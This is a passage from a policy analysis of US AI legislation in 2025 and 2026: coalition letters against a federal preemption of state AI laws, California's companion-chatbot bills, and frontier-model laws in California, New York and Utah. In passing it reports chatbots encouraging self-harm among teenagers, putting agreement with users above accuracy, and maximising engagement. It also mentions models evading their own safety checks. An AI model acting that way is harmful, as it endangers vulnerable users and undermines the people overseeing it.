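The campaign included several open letters from different organisers. Demand Progress, a progressive group that works on technology policy, sent the first on 19 May with more than 140 signatories, most of them unions, civil-rights groups, consumer groups and critics of present-day AI. Two days later Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance sent one, mainly about children, from 77 organisations (Common Sense Media (2025)). The same four groups led a longer version dated 27 June, which Encode AI (2025) announced with a total of "140+". Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, circulated it to show how many groups opposed the ban.

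The June letter has 141 signatories. About 100 are child-protection groups, broadly defined to include family-policy organisations, anti-trafficking charities and foundations that parents set up after losing a child. About 15 are present-harm groups, counting consumer, privacy and civil-rights organisations. Encode is the only catastrophic-risk group, though the Center for Humane Technology, which has ties to both AI camps, also signed. The rest are mostly law firms, professional bodies and education groups. Some of the smaller charities could reasonably be classified differently, but this would not change the proportions much.

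Two more letters followed. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to lead the first, on 30 June, which opposed a revised version of the ban. The second came after the vote and warned Congress against another attempt. The table lists the organisations that recur in these campaigns and shows which letters each signed. All of these organisations opposed the ban.

| Organisation | Demand Progress letters, May and June | Children's letter, 27 June | Letter on the revised ban, 30 June | Letter after the vote |
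|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | signed | led | led | led |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | signed | – | led | – |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | signed | – |
| Secure AI Project | – | – | – | – |
| Center for Humane Technology | – | signed | signed | signed |
| Common Sense Media | signed | led | led | led |
| Fairplay | – | led | – | led |
| ParentsTogether | – | signed | signed | signed |
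| Tech Oversight | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Tech Justice Law Project | signed | signed | – | signed |
| EPIC | signed | – | – | – |
| AI Now | – | – | – | signed |

On 30 June 2025 Data & Society and the Future of Life Institute signed the same document, which would have been surprising a year earlier. In March 2024 Data & Society, a research institute, had joined AI Now, Public Citizen and others in writing to the Commerce Secretary to object to the attention that "existential" risks were getting. They insisted that work on theoretical risks begins with the harm AI is doing to people now (Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024)).

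Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation also worked with Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition to gather signatures from 260 state lawmakers for a joint letter in June. The signatories were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, from all 50 states.

### What the letters left out

The child-safety letters did not mention catastrophic risk. In the passages that Common Sense Media published from the May letter, the signatories warned that the ban would block bills on "hyper-sexualized AI companions", social media algorithms and protections for whistleblowers. The June letter added deepfake pornography, scams against the elderly and chatbots that encourage self-harm, but did not mention weapons, loss of control or frontier models. Of all these concerns, only whistleblower protection was already a priority for catastrophic-risk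 groups, because they expect a company's staff to be the first to warn of a dangerous model. The 30 June letter, which the Future of Life Institute signed, was about children, artists and consumers.

The only joint text that raised a catastrophic risk came from groups focused on present harms. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) lists possible abuses, beginning with unfair rents and ending with "cyber attacks on critical infrastructure or the production of biological weapons." Its signatories included EPIC and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. These groups were evidently willing to sign a text that mentioned bioweapons as long as this did not displace their other concerns.

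Encode warns on its own website of both bioweapons and AI escaping human control, so it chose to leave them out of the letter it led. Americans for Responsible Innovation also chose to leave them out of its own public objection to the revised ban, which concerned children's safety laws and a Tennessee law that protects musicians. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose main concern is catastrophe, wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that hardly anyone had voiced such worries, "with the fun exception of Joe Rogan". Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was another exception, announcing that she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines".

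Mowshowitz doesn't regard the omission as dishonest. He argues that someone promoting a good bill should explain its real purpose, but someone opposing a bad one may point to any of its problems, including those that aren't their main concern. This is persuasive here because the ban would have blocked the chatbot bills, regardless of who pointed it out. A parents' group that signed the June letter was protecting its own laws and also the RAISE Act, though the letter gave no indication of this.

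Mowshowitz also said that Blackburn was "focusing on the wrong threats and concerns about AI, such as child safety". He did not speak for any organisation in the coalition, but a bereaved parent who read the remark could reasonably have wondered how many of the new allies privately agreed.

### The deal of 29 June

Blackburn had two reasons to oppose the ban. Tennessee's ELVIS Act restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice, which matters a great deal to Nashville's music business. She had also long sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that needed the support of Cruz's committee. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that would shorten the ban from ten years to five and exempt laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and people's names, voices and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico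 report that she agreed partly because she thought it would help the Kids Online Safety Act get past Cruz.

The carve-out covered those laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Just before ten o'clock that night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) published *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. They pointed out that the ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI, so AI companies bear almost all of its burden. On the most natural reading, the laws Blackburn wanted to save would not qualify for the carve-out.

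The same reasoning would defeat most chatbot laws. A state law requiring companion chatbots to direct suicidal users to a crisis line is a child-safety law, and child-safety laws are on the list of exceptions. But only chatbot companies have to comply with it, so a company could argue that it burdens AI disproportionately by design. Arnold and Bullock expected that companies could sue to block enforcement. They accepted that a court might instead apply the condition only to the last item on the list, "a body of common law". That reading would have protected the ELVIS Act but would not have helped families like Megan Garcia's, because the condition would still have covered common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence and much of product liability. Before the compromise, common law had been exempt without any such test.

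Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had developed the text "without our input", and more than 130 organisations signed the letter against it. In *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*, MacKenzie offered on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation to put reporters in touch with "parent survivors" who opposed the ban. Garcia had written to lawmakers the week before that the ban would give companies a licence to sell dangerous products "with impunity". Meanwhile, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis urged their audience to call senators and reportedly called Blackburn's office themselves.

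Blackburn withdrew that evening. She said the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Axios' *Blackburn AI pause deal off* (2025)). She added that Congress should first pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law, so she was not rejecting preemption in principle. She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the ban. The Senate voted on it after four in the morning, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill, voted no.

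The near-unanimous vote exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Cruz voted for the amendment himself, after insisting that the compromise would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. Neil Chilson, a prominent supporter of the ban, said the lopsided vote was a way for everyone to save face once the result was clear, and Mowshowitz believes him. If every Democrat backed the amendment, it needed only four Republican votes, and three Republicans (Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson) had already rebelled.

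### How much children's safety counted

Blackburn's conduct is the best evidence that child safety mattered. She accepted the ban when she believed that laws protecting children and artists were safe from it, and she withdrew her support within about a day of learning that they probably were not. But she was defending artists as well as children, and her fellow rebels had other reasons.

Most contemporary accounts give conservatives most of the credit for defeating the ban. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025) describes weeks of pressure from Republican governors, state lawmakers and think tanks. Thierer, who supported the ban, called Republican "animus" towards the big technology companies "the differentiating factor". Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban. So did 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders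 of Arkansas, and it is harder for a senator to ignore their own governor than an advocacy group from another state.

In practice, the arguments about child safety and state authority were hard to separate. The governors objected to losing "states' powers to protect our citizens", and when people asked what a state would do with those powers, the usual answer was to protect children. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf interviewed Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas. Her first thought was that the ban would undo a law on AI and children that her legislature had just passed, and the legislature would not meet again for two years.

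Concern for children's safety could not have defeated the ban alone. The Kids Online Safety Act had support from both parties but had not become law after years of effort. Stopping a bill is easier than passing one, and the governors gave Republicans a reason to defy their leadership that did not depend on liking regulation. The artists added fewer supporters, but they mattered to the senator whose vote was uncertain.

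Concern about catastrophic risk seems to have had very little to do with the ban's defeat. Transformer gives Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI much of the credit, but describes the result as a win for opponents of the technology industry, not for AI safety. It says a ban limited to laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. Nobody voted on such a ban, but Blackburn's willingness to settle on Sunday night supports this view. The compromise she accepted would have left the RAISE Act unenforceable for five years, had its wording worked.

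### The second attempt

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, tried to attach preemption to the annual National Defense Authorization Act. This time Trump publicly endorsed the idea. Demand Progress again organised a letter, dated 19 November, which more than 250 organisations signed, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Oversight (Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025)). The letter kept the sentence about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the accompanying press release now raised harm to teenagers as well. In it, Demand Progress' policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, spoke about chatbots that "contributed to multiple teen suicides".

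More than 290 state lawmakers signed a letter of their own, which Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). State attorneys general of both parties also wrote to warn of scams, "delusional" chatbot outputs and AI tools that engage children inappropriately (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). In early December Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Trump turned to an executive order later that month.

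On 2 December, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other supporters of whistleblowers told Congress that they strongly backed a pending bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but would oppose any deal that traded it for preemption. They objected on principle, but also because whistleblower protection is worth much less if there are no AI laws whose violation an employee could report.

### A shared defence

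Every partner in the campaign against the ban wanted one clause removed. That goal did not require them to agree on how states should use their powers or whose bill should go first.

The letters listed their signatories openly and there is no sign of astroturfing, but the aims were less visible. In the May letter, Encode and its co-leaders presented themselves as groups "working on the frontline" who knew what the ban would mean for "our children". The letter did not mention Encode's interest in frontier-model laws.

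The two sides helped each other. The child-protection groups supplied most of the names on the children's letters, along with parents whose testimony senators did not want to dismiss. The catastrophic-risk side brought organisers, press staff and contacts among state politicians. The most valuable contribution may have been Arnold and Bullock's close reading of the carve-out. They did it to protect laws on children and artists, but the ban's failure for any reason would also have spared frontier-model laws.

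It is much harder to find a sacrifice that one partner made for the other. The child-protection groups may have lost support for the Kids Online Safety Act. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that Blackburn's retreat had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the bill (Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025)). But the groups opposed the compromise because it would probably have failed to protect their own laws, so any loss came from pursuing their own interest. A carve-out that worked would have tested their loyalty, because Common Sense Media or Fairplay would have had to choose between a guaranteed exception for children's laws and standing by partners whose bills were still at risk. They did not face that choice in June because of how Cruz drafted the carve-out.

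Five months after the coalition's first victory, Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reported that the alliance of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Bannon's populists and the left had "held strong". However, it had reassembled against the same threat, which is easier than moving on to a new task. The letter that followed the Senate vote in July went a little beyond opposing the ban. In it, Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and their co-signatories set out what they meant by AI safety, including audits, testing before and after release, legal liability and whistleblower protection. All three kinds of group could support these measures, though the letter's examples were still about children and consumers. Amba Kak, co-director of AI Now, said "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want" (AI Now Institute's *Why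 the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*), but thought it would be harder to agree on what they did want.

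## California's two companion chatbot bills of 2025

In September 2025, California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 required warnings and a plan for dealing with users who mention suicide. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 went much further and would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan, both Democrats, backed each other's bills, but several leading child-protection groups ended up supporting only AB 1064. On 13 October, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

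### The final texts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with human-like responses that "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The bill exempts customer-service and office tools, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that do not form relationships with their users.

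AB 1064 used a different test, which its drafters took from a New York law, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). A chatbot counted as a companion only if it used its memory of earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asked emotional questions unprompted, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters.

Both definitions could include ChatGPT. Padilla thought this essential and cited Adam Raine's case in a letter to colleagues (California State Senate, 2025).

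| | SB 243 (signed) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Everyone, with extra duties towards minors | Under-18s only |
| Main rule | No companion chatbot without a published protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including referral to a crisis line | No companion chatbot for a child if it could foreseeably do any of six harmful things |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images, and against telling a minor to engage in explicit conduct | No erotic or sexually explicit interactions with a child |
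| Knowledge of age | Extra duties apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor | From 2027, the company must reasonably determine that a user is not a child |
| Enforcement | Anyone whom a violation injures can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can sue, and so can a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent |

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) lists six behaviours forbidden by AB 1064. A chatbot must not encourage a child towards self-harm, violence, drugs, alcohol or disordered eating, or encourage the child to harm others or break the law. It must not offer therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or engage in erotic exchanges. Under the last two rules, which concern design, the chatbot must not put agreeing with the user above accuracy or the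 child's safety, and the company must not put engagement above the other safeguards. The families' lawyers had alleged similar design faults in court.

SB 243 mostly requires companies to give users information. A company must tell users that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is artificial in all cases, and remind them every three hours to take a break.

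SB 243's clause on sexual content covers images and direct encouragement, but not explicit role-play in words, which Megan Garcia says her son encountered. The clause is narrower than Newsom suggested in his veto message, where he said SB 243 would "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material". The law preserves every other legal duty, so a company that follows it can still face a product-liability suit like Garcia's.

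### How both bills lost their audits

AB 1064 began as a plan for a new regulator. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025 with Common Sense Media as its sponsor. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that promotes it and often helps write it. Her office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025) announced a standards board that would assess AI products for children.

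The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes how the April version would have worked. The governor and the two houses of the legislature would each have appointed three members of the board. By January 2028 the board would have written rules sorting products into four levels of risk, an approach borrowed from the European Union's AI Act. From July 2028 each developer would have had to register its product, assess the risk level itself and undergo an independent audit. Developers of high-risk products, such as software that grades or disciplines pupils, would also have had to assess the effects before and after release. A public registry would have included summaries of the audits and any incidents.

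The highest level, "prohibited risk", included companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy with a child, manipulate the child into harmful behaviour or cause a harmful emotional attachment. An exception would have moved products necessary to a child's health or safety down to "high risk", so the committee's staff concluded that the bill did not truly ban any AI product.

Amendments in May removed the board, the risk levels and the audits. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) quotes Common Sense Media and Fairplay, who attributed the changes to "the state's current fiscal challenges". A ban that the attorney general enforces is cheaper than a regulator, which needs staff. The state's Department of Justice later estimated that the narrower bill would cost it about $500,000 or less.

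The bill still covered emotion detection, social scoring and the collection of children's biometric data, and it protected whistleblowers. Amendments in September removed all of these provisions, along with a rule on training AI with children's personal information, and left a short list of prohibitions for companion chatbots. The bill was now narrower but also blunter, because no board would issue guidance on what counted as a reasonable precaution or allow an exception for a helpful product. After May, California could no longer learn from this bill whether audits designed for children would also have caught wider dangers.

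SB 243 shrank in much the same way. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes the spring version, which would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does, or otherwise pushing them to use the product more. Every user would have received a reminder at the start of a conversation and every three hours afterwards. Independent auditors would have checked compliance, and by July the bill also required companies to publish a summary of the audit results.

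Trade groups objected that audits would be expensive and bring little benefit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) replied that without audits companies would be "grading their own homework". Bauer-Kahan chaired that committee, so its analysis was hardly neutral, but the point is fair. The Assembly nevertheless removed the audits, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025) says the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow the requirements". The limits on rewards had also been removed, although Padilla was still promoting them in his letter of 27 August.

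The reporting rules also changed, less conspicuously. The earlier bill required companies to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot brought up the subject itself. The final law instead requires them to report how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. The public will learn from these reports how often a safeguard worked, but not how often a chatbot introduced the idea of suicide, the failure that most worried the bill's first supporters.

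### The supporters part ways

Garcia led much of the early public advocacy for SB 243. Padilla wrote that she had joined him twice that year to advocate for the bill and was travelling to statehouses to ask for rules on chatbots. Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported the bill in April, and Tech Oversight's California branch had joined them by July.

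All three withdrew in the last days of the session. Wolffe, in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*, reports that Tech Oversight's director, Sacha Haworth, objected in particular to the July 2027 start date for annual reports. "Kids are dying now", Haworth said. The suicide protocol, however, took effect in January 2026. Critics had a better case against the rule that protections for minors apply only if a company knows the user is a minor. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) explains their worry that such knowledge is hard to establish, so a company can easily deny having it.

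By 10 September the Senate's list of SB 243's supporters had shrunk to three organisations: the state's psychiatric association, the National AI Youth Council and the California Initiative on Technology and Democracy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had opposed the bill but now said it would make children safer without "creating an overbroad ban on AI products", according to Lecher (2025), in *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health*.

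Padilla replied that a first law was worth having. He said SB 243 put "real protections into place" and would become "the bedrock for further regulation". The psychiatrists argued that the annual reports would help doctors and policymakers understand how chatbots affect young people, though under the final version the reports will not separate minors from adults. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records that the bill passed by 59 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate.

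AB 1064 gained supporters while SB 243 was losing them. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) announced the support of more than two dozen organisations on 8 September, including the paediatricians, Tech Oversight, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, which in April had supported the bill only if it was amended. Fairplay also supported the bill. Two weeks later, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) reported nearly 70 supporting organisations, including the California Catholic Conference. Attorney General Rob Bonta and Adam Raine's parents also urged Newsom to sign.

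The legislature's lists and Common Sense Media's announcements do not name the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Humane Technology, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Secure AI Project, ParentsTogether, EPIC or AI Now as supporters of either bill, though some may have been among the nearly 70. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) later wrote for EPIC, in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, that the six major technology bills Newsom vetoed that session would have given Californians more protection.

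Common Sense Media now described AB 1064 as "the only one that actually protects children". This was unfair, because SB 243 requires companies to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and the group had supported it until shortly before. But the group had a sound tactical reason to stop supporting it, since a governor with two bills on the same subject can sign the weaker one and say that he has acted.

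### The industry's case

Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that the trade groups split over the bills. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress accepted SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064, while TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, continued to oppose both bills.

Their main objection to AB 1064 concerned the phrase "not foreseeably capable". A language model can produce more answers than anyone can test. The CCIA coalition gave the example of a teenager who asks for healthy-eating tips. The same advice might help one user and encourage another's eating disorder, and the company may be unable to tell the two users apart. The coalition concluded that the only safe course would be to exclude everyone under 18.

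Other objections were about free speech. In its veto request, CCIA (2025) cited the Supreme Court decision that struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and said that 16- and 17-year-olds have especially strong rights. NetChoice's *One Big Beautiful Veto Request Letter* (2025) argued that the clause on factual accuracy would make the government decide what is true, including in matters of faith. The CCIA coalition raised the case of a seven-year-old who asks ChatGPT about Santa. The clause prohibited a chatbot from putting the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. It did not require every answer to be accurate, and a court could probably have distinguished telling a child a harmless story from endorsing a child's delusion.

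The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, also opposed SB 243 because it regulated what chatbots may say and how they may encourage adults to keep using them. The group thought the required "protocol" for suicidal users was too vague for companies to know whether they were complying.

The industry's arguments were weaker on evidence. In April its coalition called the fear of chatbots a "moral panic" and cited research that found no growing link between teenagers' use of digital technology and poor mental health, but admitted that no such study had looked at chatbots directly. It also cited an experiment in which primary-school pupils discussed books with a deliberately human-like chatbot and came to value the reading more. That is a real benefit, but a chatbot that discusses a fixed set of books is a very different product from an app that offers romance.

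Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million on lobbying in the first six months of the session, according to a Tech Oversight estimate reported in Nguyễn (2025), *Gavin Newsom signs law to regulate AI, protect kids and teens*. Tech Oversight opposed the companies, and its estimate covers a range of AI bills. Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Becomes Frontline in Battle Over AI Companions*, put spending on the two companion bills at "tens if not hundreds of thousands of dollars". Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a description that is plausible only if it includes the industry's lobbying on other bills.

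### Newsom's decision

Newsom adopted the industry's central argument. He called the interactions that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent", but said its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He wrote that teenagers needed to learn how AI works and how to judge its output, and that the state could not prepare them by keeping the tools from them. He promised to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

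The risk he described was real but probably smaller than he suggested. AB 1064 applied only to chatbots with all three companion features, so a company could have offered teenagers a homework assistant that did not remember personal details or ask about their feelings. Bauer-Kahan similarly said the bill still allowed educational tools. But the company would have had to switch those features off reliably in a system whose output it cannot fully predict, and to work out which users were under 18. A cautious legal department might well have preferred to turn all minors away. A standard of reasonable care would have addressed much of this objection, but it would have led to more argument in court over what was reasonable.

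The veto message also supports the concern that a weak bill would displace a strong one. Newsom cited SB 243 at length as proof that he had already acted, and Lima-Strong reports that his office had been consulted on that bill's final amendments. Still, he might have vetoed AB 1064 even if it had been the only bill, which would have left California without either law.

Other laws gave the advocates some of what they wanted. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025), from the governor's office, lists a law that forbids chatbots to pose as health professionals and AB 1043, which requires operating systems and app stores to supply information about users' ages. That information could eventually give companies the knowledge on which SB 243's duties towards minors depend. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI*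 (2025) describes AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 may matter more to families already in court than either companion bill.

The legislature did not override the veto, and in January 2026 it struck the matter from its agenda, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1064*. By then Common Sense Media was pursuing a ballot measure, which MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* describes.

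### New York and Utah

New York enacted a companion chatbot law earlier in 2025 than California, with similar provisions on transparency and safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Both laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's reminders that the chatbot is not human go to users of every age, so companies don't have to work out who is a minor to send them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce New York's law, whereas in California an injured user can sue.

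Utah's HB 452, also from 2025, covers chatbots that offer something resembling therapy. It requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts advertising in conversations and the sale of users' health information. Utah therefore permits a product that AB 1064 would have kept from children unless a licensed professional supervised it.

### SB 53 and the question of help in return

Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's law on frontier models, two weeks before he decided on the chatbot bills. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes its approach as "trust but verify". Developers of the most capable models must publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.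 The death of one teenager would not meet that definition, and the law does not cover most companion apps because their makers do not train frontier models.

Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on economic inequality. Of the catastrophic-risk groups, only Encode also appears among the named supporters of AB 1064, and none appears on the lists for SB 243. In Common Sense Media's announcement of 8 September, Encode's vice president for public policy, Adam Billen, named Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer and said children's safety was "not negotiable". SB 53 was still before the legislature at the time.

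The timing of Encode's support is some evidence against issue-borrowing. The legislature's lists of supporters for April and July include Common Sense Media but not Encode. Encode appears in September, after AB 1064 had lost the audits and incident reports that most resembled its own proposals for frontier models, and just as the whistleblower protections were also being removed. A group that wanted the children's bill mainly to advance its own ideas would have had more reason to back the spring version. But the Raines had sued OpenAI in late August, and chatbots were suddenly in the news. It also took Encode little effort to add its name and a statement to a letter with two dozen other signatories.

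There is less evidence that the child-protection groups helped the campaign for SB 53, the frontier-model bill. Common Sense Media's announcements about AB 1064 that September and October do not mention SB 53, even though both bills were before the same legislature and then the same governor. The groups may still have supported it, since organisations often register support for a bill without publicising it, but the visible help in this session went mainly from Encode to the children's campaign. Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight and the paediatricians gave up the most. They withdrew their support for a bill that was about to become law because they wanted stronger protection for children, which was their own cause.

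## Parents and the frontier-model bills in New York and Utah

In December 2025, more than 150 parents asked New York Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, a frontier-model bill that deals with disasters that kill or injure many people. A month later, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced a bill that combined similar rules with protection for children. Bereaved parents supported that bill too, but it failed after the White House opposed it. Conservative critics accused its backers of using children to get AI regulation into Republican states.

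### What the RAISE Act required

Field (2025), in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*, describes the version of the New York bill that the legislature passed in June 2025. It applied to developers of the largest models, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. They would have to publish safety plans and report large-scale safety incidents to the state's attorney general, and they could not release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

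Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from the model either helping someone create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The ban on releasing dangerous models went further than the disclosure rules in California's SB 53.

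### The parents' letter

Tech Oversight and ParentsTogether Action, the campaigning arm of ParentsTogether, organised the letter to Hochul (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). It is dated 12 December and carries about 160 names, nearly all given as a first name and an initial. Some signatories said they had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media. The shortened names protect grieving families from harassment, but they also prevent outsiders from checking who signed or how many were bereaved.

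The parents argued mainly from their experience of social media. They wrote that those companies had known their products were hurting young people and had done nothing while legislators hesitated. They added that the largest AI companies were now putting their most powerful models into products that millions of minors use, and that a company that discovered an extreme danger could keep it secret. They thought a company confident in its product should welcome the chance to prove it safe through testing.

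They were open about the bill's main purpose. The letter mentions tests for catastrophic risks, large-scale automated crime, bioweapons and models that evade their own safety checks. The children's letters that Encode helped lead against the federal ban that summer had left all of this out.

One claim in the letter was wrong or at least badly stretched. The parents wrote that a company would have to hold back a model with "catastrophic" failures, and their first example was a model that "encourages self-harm in minors". A chatbot that encouraged one teenager, or even a few dozen, would fall far short of the 100 victims required by the definition Field quotes, and its conduct would also have to amount to one of the specified crimes. The law would therefore probably not have covered the child of a parent who signed because of that example.

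However, the organisers were ParentsTogether, a parents' group, and Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies. If anyone was stretching a children's cause to fit a frontier-model bill, it was not a catastrophic-risk group. The two organisers were rallying their own supporters behind a bill that offered children little direct protection, and this kind of help in return was hard to find in California.

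### Industry opposition and the signed law

The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Intel, had called the bill "unworkable" in June. The trade group NetChoice asked Hochul to veto it, arguing that it would punish developers for what criminals do with their tools and that forcing companies to make disclosures raised First Amendment concerns.

Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million, chose Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's authors and a Democrat running for Congress, as its first target. The committee's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that Bores was acting as a tool of effective altruism. Bores replied that his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".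 A few days later, the committee's non-profit arm began running advertisements that called for AI standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win. Both sides evidently thought that appealing to child safety would help their case.

The parents had asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed, but in the week of their letter she reportedly proposed rewriting nearly all of it in terms friendlier to the companies. On 20 December, Tech Oversight Project (2025) announced that she had signed the act, and it credited parents with pushing it "over the finish line". Its summary of the law lists safety plans, incident reports and a new state office to oversee them, but not the ban on releasing dangerous models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.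 They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

The parents therefore got a law but not the text they had asked for. It is also unclear how much they influenced Hochul, since both houses had passed the bill six months before the parents wrote and she was already negotiating its contents.

Bores narrowly lost the congressional primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result was hardly a rejection of the act. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the committee's attacks made him well known (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*).

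### Utah's HB 286

Fiefia had worked as a salesperson at Google, where he managed a team that helped companies adopt an early AI model. His bill used the same kind of thresholds as other frontier-model laws. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and put most duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue of at least $500 million. These companies would have had to write, publish and follow a public safety plan. Those running a popular chatbot would also have needed a child protection plan. The table compares the two plans, using the text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

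| | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Every large frontier developer | A large frontier developer whose chatbot has at least 1 million monthly users and is likely to attract minors |
| Harm it addresses | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes, or loss of control | Behaviour towards a minor that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress |
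| Before release | Publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessment for a new frontier model | Publish a summary of the child-safety assessment for a new model used in the chatbot |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 15 days |

Only the attorney general could have enforced the plans, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay, according to the Better Utah Institute (2026).

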